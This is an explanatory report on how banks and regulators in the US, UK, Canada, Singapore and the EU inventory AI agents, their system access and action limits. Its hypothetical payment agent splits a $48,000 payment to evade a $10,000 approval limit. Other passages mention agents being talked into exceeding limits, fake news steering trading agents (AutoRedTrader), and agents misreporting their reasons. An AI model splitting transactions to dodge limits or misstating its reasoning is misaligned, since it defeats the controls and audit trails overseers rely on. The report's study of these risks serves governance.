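# Registers and audit trails for AI agents in banks: systems touched, action limits and evidence

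## What are AI agents in banks, and why keep a register of them?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal and carries them out through other systems. In a bank, those systems hold customer records and move money. An agent might look up an account, correct a payment instruction or draft a reply to a client, and in some cases it can also carry out a payment or trade. A register is the bank's list of its AI agents, including those on trial as well as those in live use. Banks have kept inventories of their quantitative models for years, but agents fit poorly in them, and current US guidance on model risk does not cover agents.

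Definitions of an agent differ in what they stress. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a non-binding consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It defines agentic AI as systems designed to "autonomously perform complex and extended tasks", often with limited human oversight. Autonomy is an awkward test for a register, because a bank can nearly always argue that somebody is watching. It is easier to establish whether software uses other systems and picks its own steps in doing so.

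### The parts of an agent

An agent has five parts. The model, usually a large language model (an AI model that works with text), determines the next step. The instructions set the goal and the rules. The memory holds what has happened so far in the case, and sometimes notes from earlier cases. The tools are connections to other systems, and the permissions determine what the agent can do through them. Read access lets the agent see data in a system, while write access lets it change data or start an action there.

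These parts work in a loop. The model receives the instructions, the memory and the case at hand, and produces text. The text may be a tool call, which is a single request to another system, such as looking up an account or releasing a payment. If the permissions allow the request, ordinary software around the model passes it on and adds the result to the memory. The model then runs again with the longer memory, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The agent can act on the bank's systems only through tool calls, so a supervisor learns more from its tools and permissions than from the name of its model.

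BNY, a New York bank that safeguards and settles securities for other institutions, uses an agent to repair addresses on cross-border payments, according to *The making of a frontier firm* by Microsoft, one of its technology suppliers. The agent reads the address and calls a mapping service to determine whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a human to review. It needs read access to the payment and some write access to submit the correction, but not permission to release the money.

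In *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), Hui Gong, a researcher at University College London, instead divides an agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. These layers follow the path from incoming information to a financial action, which suits a study of markets. A bank can list the five parts above because it has to install or configure them.

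The definition excludes much of the software that banks also call AI, such as credit scoring models, which take in data about a borrower and return a number or a decision. The Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank whose models flagged over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments. The models only issued alerts, and the bank then approached the borrowers and restructured the debt where it could.

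A chatbot converses with a customer. A well-known example is Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, which has had more than 3.5 billion client interactions, according to *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026). The boundary between chatbots and agents is blurry. The Financial Stability Board notes that chatbots and virtual assistants can handle payments and loan requests as well as routine queries. A chatbot that can start a payment has a tool and write access, but it is still a chatbot if it takes the customer through a fixed payment form. Whatever the bank calls it, it is an agent if the model works out which systems to use and in what order.

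Fixed automation scripts change data in bank systems, often a lot of it, but a programmer chooses every step in advance. BNY tried them for payment repairs before it built the agent. Its staff had to program them to go through every screen in a mix of old and new systems. Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in BNY's operations, told Microsoft that with all the maintenance "the humans were effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

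The agent avoids that brittleness but is less predictable. One of the Financial Stability Board's worked examples describes an agent that uses a language model and has a short, well-defined list of tasks. Because the model's output is probabilistic, the agent might duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or attempt something outside its range. The institution therefore bars the agent from all financial transactions until it has tested the agent further, including by trying to talk it into exceeding its limits.

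### What banks run in late 2026

BNY has gone furthest in treating agents as employees. Each of its "digital employees" combines several agents and has its own login, an employee number and a human supervisor. The bank had more than 100 in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), and their work ranged from fixing payments to repairing code. Microsoft later put the number at nearly 140. Besides the address repairs, one of them handles client questions about payments. It reads the email, judges how urgent it is, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review. Microsoft reports that payment checks which once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. These figures come from a satisfied customer and appear on its supplier's website,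 and they cover speed and backlog but not error rates.

At UBS, agents gather information from meetings, accounts and emails and send advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example about an annuity that is about to mature. Once an adviser approves a transaction, the agents can also execute trades and money transfers, the bank's head of AI product told Reuters, as retold by Almazora (2026) in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. As at BNY, a person must approve the action first, but the UBS agents' write access includes moving money.

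The Financial Stability Board describes another live agent, at an unnamed large international bank. It looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025, though the Board says only that the agent helped.

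Bank of America has been more careful. In the summer of 2026 it gave EricaAssist, which it calls an agent, to more than 18,000 customer service staff. Kell reports that the tool offers guidance during calls and has shortened them by nearly a minute on average. From that description, it appears to advise staff and change nothing itself, so it is unclear whether it meets the definition used here. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's chief technology and information officer, has held back on agents that act autonomously, and feels vindicated by a run of incidents with rogue agents elsewhere.

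Much of the rest is still being tested or planned. In a June 2026 survey, the accounting firm KPMG found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, but this widely reported figure does not show how many had agents in live use. Goldman Sachs is working with the AI company Anthropic to develop agents for transaction accounting, client vetting and onboarding, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). Morgan Stanley already has agents that help its advisers with routine tasks. In July it was still preparing to test assistants that deal with clients at any hour, and it promised that agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

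JPMorgan's plans are the most ambitious of these. In June 2026 the bank planned to introduce agents later that year that could work for hours without human intervention, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026). Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, gave a shorter time, saying that such agents "can run for an hour or two" and that the bank would have them in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). JPMorgan's researchers have also described eight agents that shift money between asset classes as market conditions change. Almazora reports that all eight beat a standard mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, adjusted for risk, but only in backtests, which run a strategy on past prices with no client money at stake.

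So the live agents involved in payments mostly stop and wait for a person. This fits Gong's expectation that agents will have "bounded autonomy" in the near term, working under supervision within human decision processes. The evidence calls for some caution because nearly all of it comes from banks and their suppliers, who have good reason to emphasise both how fast the agents are and how well people supervise them.

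It is also hard to say how many agents a bank has, because the large published figures usually count something else. JPMorgan has about a thousand AI use cases in operation, 5% of them with a significant impact, according to Ducellier (2026), but that total covers AI of every kind. Citigroup's 65 million "AI interactions" come from Stylus, a tool that summarises, compares and translates documents. PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* lists around 220 AI solutions in production and roughly 140 digital employees, and adds that more than half of BNY's staff are building agents into their own work. Half of BNY's staff is tens of thousands of people, so the bank could have 140 agents or many thousands. A supervisor would want to know which, but the published figures don't show it.

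### Who needs a register, and what it must answer

A supervisor is the public authority that oversees a bank, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States or the European Central Bank for the largest banks in the euro area. An examiner is an official who inspects the bank on the supervisor's behalf. Examiners read documents, interview staff and pick samples to test. They rely heavily on the bank's own lists to pick those samples.

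Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that does the work and owns its risks, such as the payments department. The second line is risk management and compliance, which set the rules and challenge the business unit's judgement. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of the other two. It checks whether they are doing their jobs and reports to the board. For an agent that repairs payments, the payments department would write the register entry, the risk managers would question it, and the auditors would compare it with what they find in the systems.

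All of these people can miss an agent that nobody has told them about. The Financial Stability Board warns of "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees adopt without authorisation or put to unapproved uses, which make it harder for the institution to see and manage its risks. An unregistered agent, meaning one in use or on trial that is missing from the register, can also appear without any employee breaking the rules. It may be a pilot that quietly became permanent, or a feature that a supplier added to a product the bank already had. For this reason, some international banks now check their suppliers' release notes for new AI features.

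For every agent, the register and the logs behind it must show which systems the agent can reach, how much it can do on its own, and what it did. The bank decides the first two before the agent starts work, so they belong in the register. Only logs can show what the agent then did. The bank needs all three, because a complete list of systems doesn't show how much money is at stake, and a spending limit means little if nobody can check afterwards whether the agent kept to it.

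This section is about the agents a bank runs or buys. Customers have also begun to use their own agents to contact banks, and banks disagree about whether to let them in. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). Morgan Stanley, by contrast, is opening the platforms on which companies administer their employees' stock plans to its corporate clients' agents. Almazora reports that it means to extend this to all 3,400 of those clients by 2027. When an outside agent contacts a bank, the bank has to establish whose agent it is and whether the customer really authorised it. This requires separate identity checks, because a register of the bank's own agents cannot settle either question.

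### The payment repair agent

In a fictional example, a bank runs an agent that corrects rejected business payments. The agent can read customer records, customer emails and the payment queue, where rejected payments wait for correction. It can also read the results of sanctions screening, which checks payments against lists of people and organisations the bank must not deal with. It can write to the payment queue and to the case notes, the bank's running record of each repair. The agent may release payments of up to $10,000 each on its own, but a person must approve larger ones.

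One day the agent is paying a $48,000 invoice for a business customer. It uses bank details it finds in an email, but they are false. The agent sends the money as five payments of $9,600, and all of it goes to the wrong account.

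## Why are agents missing from banks' model inventories?

After the $48,000 loss, an examiner might ask the bank for its model inventory, the list of quantitative models it relies on. The payment repair agent may well not be on it. US guidance on model risk has excluded agents since April 2026, so a bank can leave them off the list and still follow the guidance. Model inventories weren't designed to record which systems an agent can change or how much money it can release, so even a bank that did list the agent would probably describe its language model and say little about either.

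### What a model inventory holds

Banks use models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank can lose money if a model is wrong or if staff use it for a purpose it does not suit. Model risk management is the rules and practices banks use to list, validate and monitor their models. Validation is a check that a model works as intended, usually by people who did not build it.

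For fifteen years, the main US text on model risk was the letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is no longer in force, but it shaped the inventories that large banks have today. The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defined a model as a quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be qualitative, or even an expert's opinion, but the output had to be quantitative.

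The two agencies wanted banks to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. In the letter's attachment, which the OCC (2011) also issued as a bulletin, they suggested what each entry should contain:

- the model's purpose, its expected and actual use, and any restrictions on that use
- its inputs and their sources, any other models inside it, and its outputs
- whether it is working properly, when it last changed, and any exceptions to the bank's policy
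- the people responsible for developing and validating it, and the dates of past and planned validation

The agencies also wanted one person or team to keep the list for the whole bank, and internal audit to assess whether it was accurate and complete. A register of agents needs an owner and an independent check too.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a new text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

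The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model. A model must now be "complex", and mathematical theory alone no longer qualifies a method as one. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The law firm Orrick compares the old and new guidance in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and advises banks to reassess their inventories, because some tools may no longer need full treatment.

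The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it has unusually many models or unusually complex ones. SR 11-7 had applied to every bank that the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for the bank's size.

Even for ordinary models, the agencies now ask less of an inventory. In 2011 they wrote that banks "should" maintain one and listed suggested contents. In 2026 they dropped the list, described maintaining an inventory as "common industry practice", and said only that an effective one has enough information for a bank to understand its model risks.

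The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but its status was less clear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

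In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say each bank should use its existing approach to risk and governance to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. So they still expect banks to govern their agents, but they do not ask for a list of them.

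Other kinds of AI remain in scope, which can have odd results. If an agent that handles loan applications consults a credit scoring model, the model belongs in the inventory but the agent does not, even though the agent decides when to consult the model and what to do with the score.

### The promised request for information

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, urged the federal government to clarify how the guidance on model risk and on suppliers applies to AI (CBA, 2025). The agencies have since said that the model risk guidance does not apply to agents. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the three agencies also plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and on banks' use of AI in particular, including agentic AI.

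The agencies' request had apparently not appeared by early December. It is missing from the OCC's *2026 News Releases*, which run to 4 December, and *2026 Bulletins*, which run to 2 December. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC are unlikely to have issued it alone, since the agencies planned to issue it jointly. The request will cover agents, but what it will ask about them is therefore unknown. Meanwhile, examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

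### Would an agent count as a model in the UK or Canada?

The UK and Canada both define models more broadly. In the UK, *SS1/23* (2023) sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, expects of banks. It took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7, except that the output can be qualitative, so a language model that reads a customer's email and produces corrected payment details easily fits it. The PRA did not make AI a separate category. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the PRA policy statement that accompanied SS1/23, describes AI as a modelling technique whose risks matter as far as they affect the use of models generally.

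In the UK, the PRA's statement SS1/23 applies only to banks that have the PRA's approval to calculate their capital requirements using their own internal models. Those banks should keep a comprehensive model inventory, according to the National Law Review's summary. SS1/23 does not cover other banks, however many agents they run.

Canada's version has no such gap. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all models at every institution OSFI regulates, except pension plans. When some respondents to the consultation complained that the definition of a model was too broad, OSFI replied that it had left the definition broad on purpose. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline applies "regardless of the technology used".

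How an agent fits E-23's definition of a model is less obvious. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall (2026) lists the definition's three components: data inputs, a process that identifies relationships between them, and a result that presents the outputs usefully to business lines and control functions. A tool call that releases a payment fits the third component awkwardly, because it goes to another computer system. But the guideline's definition of AI includes systems whose decisions "can influence physical or virtual environments" and whose autonomy varies, which closely matches an agent that releases payments. Given OSFI's deliberately broad approach, a Canadian bank would struggle to argue that such an agent contains no model. It would also struggle to leave that model out of its inventory, which covers models with "non-negligible inherent risk", according to Mondaq's *Model Risk Governance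 for Financial Institutions*.

The British and Canadian texts are supervisory expectations rather than statutes, but they give large British banks and all federally regulated Canadian banks a reason to list an agent's model. American banks currently lack that reason. Singapore's guidelines, which include agents, are also supervisory expectations.

### Does the exclusion create the gap?

The American Banker article argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models, but that putting nothing in its place is dangerous. That criticism is fair when it comes to whether agents are listed at all. Without the exclusion, an examiner could have cited the guidance when asking why an agent was missing from the inventory.

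Agents fitted the guidance badly even before April 2026. SR 11-7 required a quantitative output, and the repair agent produces text and tool calls. Its language model calculates probabilities for each next word, but the bank does not use them as estimates of anything. In a 2011 footnote, the Federal Reserve put qualitative approaches outside the guidance while still expecting banks to control them rigorously, which is much the same way agents are treated now. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that supervisors had over time applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose and "in unintended ways".

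A better test is to suppose the repair agent had been in scope all along and fill in the entry that the 2011 guidance suggested.

| Suggested item | Likely entry for the repair agent | Use in explaining the $48,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct rejected business payments | Explains why the agent was handling the invoice |
| Inputs and sources | Customer records, customer emails, payment queue, sanctions screening results | Points to the false bank details in the email |
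| Outputs | Corrected payment details | Omits the agent's power to release the money |
| Restrictions on use | Business payments only | Could include the $10,000 limit, if someone thought to add it |
| Validation | Date and result of accuracy tests | Says nothing about several payments for one invoice |
| People responsible | Names of developers and validators | Gives the examiner someone to call |

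The entry has some value because its list of inputs covers part of the agent's read access and would lead an examiner to the emails. But a model's inputs are the data it normally uses, and the agent may be able to read a dozen other systems that it has never needed. The entry also doesn't cover write access. The 2011 list was only a set of general guidelines, so a bank could have added the agent's access and limits, but it would then have been building a register of agents inside its model inventory.

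Agents can also be missing because the inventory counts models. Dozens of agents can run on the same language model from the same supplier. A bank could list that model once, validate it properly and have a complete inventory that doesn't mention any of the agents. Changes to an agent can go unrecorded for the same reason. If somebody raises the repair agent's limit from $10,000 to $100,000, the possible loss on each payment grows tenfold, but the model stays the same, so nobody has an obvious reason to validate it again or update its entry.

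The OCC has since given a supporting example in a framework published in November 2026 to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", its new name for AI, taken from an executive order. The OCC (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Under the April definition, software that follows fixed rules usually isn't a model, so deleting the footnote about agentic AI would not bring such an agent into the inventory.

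The exclusion explains why some agents have no entry, but not why permissions and limits are missing, since a bank in Toronto or London could leave those out of a model inventory as easily as one in New York.

### Should banks manage agents as models?

The argument for treating agents as models is mostly about independence. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent that trades securities as a model that someone other than its developers must validate, monitor and audit. An IT department can determine whether an agent has permission to read emails, but it has no particular reason to ask how easily a false email fools the agent. Validators do ask such questions. In AutoRedTrader, an experiment the survey covers, researchers fed invented financial news to trading agents. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed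 the trade. Permissions don't prevent this, because the agent makes the bad trade with access it legitimately has.

Ren and colleagues also describe why agents strain the framework. Existing controls rest on the assumptions that the logic behind a decision is written down, that the system's state is the firm's own books, and that a validated version will respond the same way to the same inputs. An agent can give a misleading account of its reasons, keep notes in its memory that affect later decisions, and respond differently to identical inputs. The supplier may also update the model, so that the version in use is no longer the one the bank validated. Validation is still useful, but one done months ago is much weaker evidence of how an agent behaves now than of how a credit scoring model does.

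Some state officials want firmer rules than any guidance would provide. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. They object to leaving agents out, but that does not necessarily mean they want agents in model inventories.

Bowman is the most senior advocate of the alternative. She expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of agents, and she worries that supervisory guidance can hinder innovation. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the April guidance for similar reasons. Such practices include technology risk management, control over who can access which systems, and third-party (supplier) risk management. They suit agents well in one respect, because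 the staff who manage access can see that the repair agent has permission to release payments and can revoke it.

The weakness of this approach is that it scatters the facts about an agent across departments. One knows the agent's permissions, another holds the supplier's contract, and a third set the payment limit. Despite its criticism of the exclusion, the American Banker article recommends much the same approach, in which records management, procurement, legal, audit, risk and compliance must all adapt. That is sensible, but it leaves no single function responsible for the whole job. One of the frameworks, the guidance on third parties, is also unfinished. Bowman called it "vague in its scope and application", and the agencies proposed a replacement in September, then extended the comment period in November.

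The OCC's November framework falls between the two positions. Examiners can use it alongside a bank's existing practices, including model risk management, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for agents, and that a bank's inventory may link an agent's permitted systems and actions to its owner and its monitoring. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, so it does not require these links.

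Whether an agent is a model therefore matters less than it might seem from the debate. Validation assesses how often the agent decides badly, while access controls and limits restrict the harm a bad decision can do. The repair agent needed a validator to test it with false emails and a limit that applied to the invoice as well as to each payment. The bank also needed to record the two together for them to be much use to the examiner afterwards.

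### US duties that apply anyway

The exclusion affects only model risk guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC says in its framework that banks' legal obligations are the same whether a person, a script or an agent does the work. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, also stresses that other regulations on what banks do with AI's output have not changed. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

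Supervisors' broadest tool is the power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. This power covers agents, but it may be hard to use against a bank merely for lacking a register. Bowman has said that the Federal Reserve is concentrating on material financial risks and the problems that cause banks to fail. In August 2026 the agencies issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices as part of the same shift. An examiner could probably do little about a missing register unless it was linked to a serious loss.

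More specific laws are easier to enforce. When the agencies replaced SR 11-7, they also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering, but the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, still applies. In October 2026 the OCC imposed a $750 million assessment on Bank of America for deficient anti-money-laundering compliance. A bank whose agent clears suspicious payments cannot defend itself by saying that the agent was outside the model guidance. Securities firms, including those that belong to banking groups, must also keep records of orders. Ren and colleagues point out that these records still show what an agent ordered but no longer show why.

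Banks also have to tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The $48,000 fraud is probably too small to count. A stolen login for the repair agent could count, since the agent can read customer records and emails. None of these rules requires the bank to list its agents, but without a list its staff would have to spend part of those 36 hours finding out what the agent could reach.

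## What do regulators now ask banks to record about agents?

Outside model risk management, no major regime appears to require a bank to record which systems an agent can change, or how much money it can commit without a person's approval. Singapore comes closest to asking for a register of agents, because its new guidelines cover agents and expect banks to keep an inventory of AI. The EU has two binding laws on record-keeping, but the AI Act's database covers a narrow set of uses, and the main register under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lists contracts with suppliers. In the United States, SR 26-2 left agents out of the model risk guidance, and the texts that do discuss them are advisory.

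### Singapore's AI inventory

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on managing the risks of AI. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists AI agents among those forms. The guidelines are much wider in scope than the UK's SS1/23.

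The guidelines are supervisory expectations, not law. A bank commits no offence by departing from them, but MAS can consider the departure when it assesses the bank's risk. American banks face less pressure under SR 26-2.

*Singapore*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, summarises a draft that MAS consulted on in November 2025. Under the draft, institutions that use AI as an integrated part of their business should keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of their AI "use cases, systems or models". Each entry should contain "key attributes", and institutions should regularly review whether these take account of newer kinds of AI. The summary mentions no requirement to record an agent's permissions or limits.

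Whether a bank lists use cases, systems or models affects how clearly its register shows agents. In the draft, a model turns data and assumptions into outputs such as estimates or decisions. A system can combine models with other components, and a use case is the real-world job that the model or system does. For the payment repair agent, the model is the language model, the system is that model together with its tools, and the use case is correcting rejected payments. A list of systems would come closest to a register of agents. A list of use cases could include "payment repair" without mentioning that an agent does the work.

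ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial and related firms in Asia, saw a different problem in the same wording. It told MAS it was unclear whether several agents running on one AI system would each need an entry, and warned that separate entries could make the inventory unmanageable. That is a fair concern at a bank like BNY, where more than half the staff are building agents. But agents on the same system can have very different permissions. If an agent that only looks up payments shares an entry with one that releases them, an examiner can't tell from the inventory that one of them can move money.

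ASIFMA also wanted full entries only for higher-risk uses, with a minimal version for the rest. How much information examiners would lose depends on how banks judge risk. Under the draft, banks should consider at least the AI's impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. ASIFMA objected to making complexity a main factor, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses AI and what happens when it goes wrong. This is right for agents, since even a simple one is risky if it can release money.

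The draft also told banks to assess each use twice, first ignoring their controls and then taking them into account. The repair agent's $10,000 limit is a control, so a careful assessor would estimate the possible losses with and without it. The assessor would have to find out the limit and would probably write it down, but it might be recorded in a risk assessment that isn't linked to the inventory.

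Two of the industry's other questions affect which agents a bank lists. The draft excluded some simple uses, such as summarising research papers, but ASIFMA could not tell whether the exclusions also applied to the inventory. It also asked what counts as AI use in Singapore when a global bank runs one platform for many countries. For instance, an agent in London might repair payments for customers with accounts in Singapore. ASIFMA wanted banks to be able to keep a single global or regional inventory, which seems reasonable if MAS can easily pick out the agents that matter to it.

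MAS appears to be strict about suppliers' AI. ASIFMA had suggested that the guidelines cover only AI that an institution procures, not AI that suppliers use in their own operations or to deliver a service. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), institutions are accountable for AI used in delivered services, including AI that third parties develop or operate. A bank would therefore struggle to justify leaving an agent off its inventory just because a supplier runs it.

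#### The dates in 2027 and 2028

The guidelines take effect in two phases. Tan reports that institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers capability and controls over the AI life cycle, from development to retirement.

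The draft classed the inventory as a risk management system, along with the processes for identifying AI and assessing its risk. It classed human oversight, auditability, monitoring and change management as life cycle controls. If MAS kept that arrangement, a bank will have to list its repair agent by October 2027 but will have another year to meet the expectations on overseeing the agent and managing changes to it. That order makes sense because a bank can't oversee agents it hasn't found. Under that timetable, an agent's presence on the inventory in early 2028 will be weak evidence of how well the bank controls it.

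MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. ASIFMA had complained that the draft acknowledged agents but still seemed to rely on assumptions from traditional machine learning. But it did not want detailed rules, because they could quickly become obsolete. Its members were divided over whether MAS should offer an optional inventory template, since some feared it would become compulsory in practice.

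Many banks will have to design their inventories before they know what MAS will want to see about agents, and may have to add fields later. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS has not committed to making a supervisory requirement of SAFR, an industry framework for checking agents' actions before they happen.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board wrote its sound practices for all types of financial institution. It calls them a menu and does not intend them as an international standard. It expects smaller institutions to use only the relevant ones. A bank that adopts them must still follow local law.

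Four of the practices deal with governance across the organisation, such as the board's role and who is accountable for what. Six deal with particular uses of AI: assessing their risk, selecting models, governing data, explaining outputs, testing performance and arranging human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and suppliers. The Financial Stability Board says some practices matter more for certain technologies, and gives the autonomy of agents as an example. It also says human oversight should suit the autonomy of each use as well as its risk and complexity.

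These practices would help with some of the repair agent's problems. The Financial Stability Board wants institutions to assess the risk of each use at the start and again later, which would give a bank a reason to review the agent after somebody raised its payment limit.

The Financial Stability Board does not list keeping an inventory in its summary of the 12 practices, though the chapter on governance has a part on documentation. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) explicitly advises institutions to consider maintaining a centralised AI inventory. The law firm expects the practices to influence supervisors, which is plausible because the Board's members include the Federal Reserve, MAS and other authorities that supervise large banks. A supervisor who wanted a list of the systems that agents can write to would still have to go beyond the practices.

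The final report was due in October 2026, according to Orrick (2026). In August, the document history on the Board's website ended with the comments received by the July deadline (FSB, 2026). Banks should check for a final version before relying on the June wording, particularly on agents. The Board asked in the consultation whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agentic AI, so it could well have changed this part.

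### Advice for American brokers and banks

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States, including the brokerage arms of banking groups but not the banks themselves. Its rules would cover an agent that executes trades for advisers, like those at UBS, if it worked for a US brokerage firm, but not an agent that repairs payments inside a bank.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that an AI agent may act without a person's approval or go beyond what its user intended or authorised. It also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor which systems an agent can access, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does.

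FINRA does not tell firms to put any of this in a register, and its report creates no new legal requirements. FINRA's existing rules still apply whatever technology a firm uses, including the rule that firms maintain a system to supervise their business. An examiner could ask under that rule how a firm supervises a trading agent. The firm would need a good answer, but not necessarily a list of every system the agent can write to.

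For banks, the closest American equivalent is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. The industry developed it with the Treasury's support, and its use is voluntary. It contains 230 control objectives for managing AI. A questionnaire places the institution at one of four stages of AI adoption, and the stage determines which objectives are relevant. A bank just starting to try AI has fewer objectives to work through than one that uses it throughout the business.

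The framework adapts a 2023 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's version calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. The accompanying playbook suggests that an inventory might include system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of the people responsible. These records would help a bank's staff shut down the repair agent after the fraud. They would show an examiner what the agent had been allowed to do beforehand only if the documentation happened to include it.

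Treasury backing gives the framework some influence, but an examiner cannot cite it as a rule. If a bank says it follows the framework, the examiner can then ask to see the inventory and compare it with what the bank has told its board.

### The EU AI Act's database

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It doesn't mention AI agents by name, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them, since it covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". But whether a system must be registered in the Act's EU database depends on what the system is for and who supplies it.

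The duty applies mainly to providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act lists the high-risk uses, and the most important one for banks is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. That entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list also includes some uses in recruitment and staff management.

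A bank that builds an agent to assess people's loan applications is the provider and has to register the agent before putting it into service. If the bank buys a finished agent instead, the supplier has to register it. The bank is then only a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, and deployers have to register their use only if they are public authorities or act for them. If ten banks used the same lending agent with different permissions, the database would contain only the supplier's entry.

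If a bank repurposes a general-purpose AI system to assess borrowers, the bank becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties. This could easily happen with agents, because a department can often give an existing agent a new job by rewriting its instructions.

The entry for a high-risk system has to include:

- the provider's name and contact details, and the system's trade name
- the system's intended purpose, and the components and functions it supports
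- a brief description of the data it uses and how it operates
- whether it is in service, and in which EU countries
- the declaration that it complies with the Act, and instructions for using it

The public would learn from this that the lending agent exists and roughly what it does, but not which of a particular bank's systems it can change or the largest loan it can approve alone. The instructions for use might cover some of these details, but a supplier writes them for all its customers and doesn't know what permissions each bank will grant.

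The technical documentation that the Act requires from providers comes closer to a list of systems. Where relevant, it must explain how the AI system interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. For a lending agent that a bank built itself, this should cover the customer database and the system that pays out loans. Authorities can ask to see the documentation, but it does not appear in the public database. Providers also don't have to separate systems the agent can read from those it can change, or state a maximum value.

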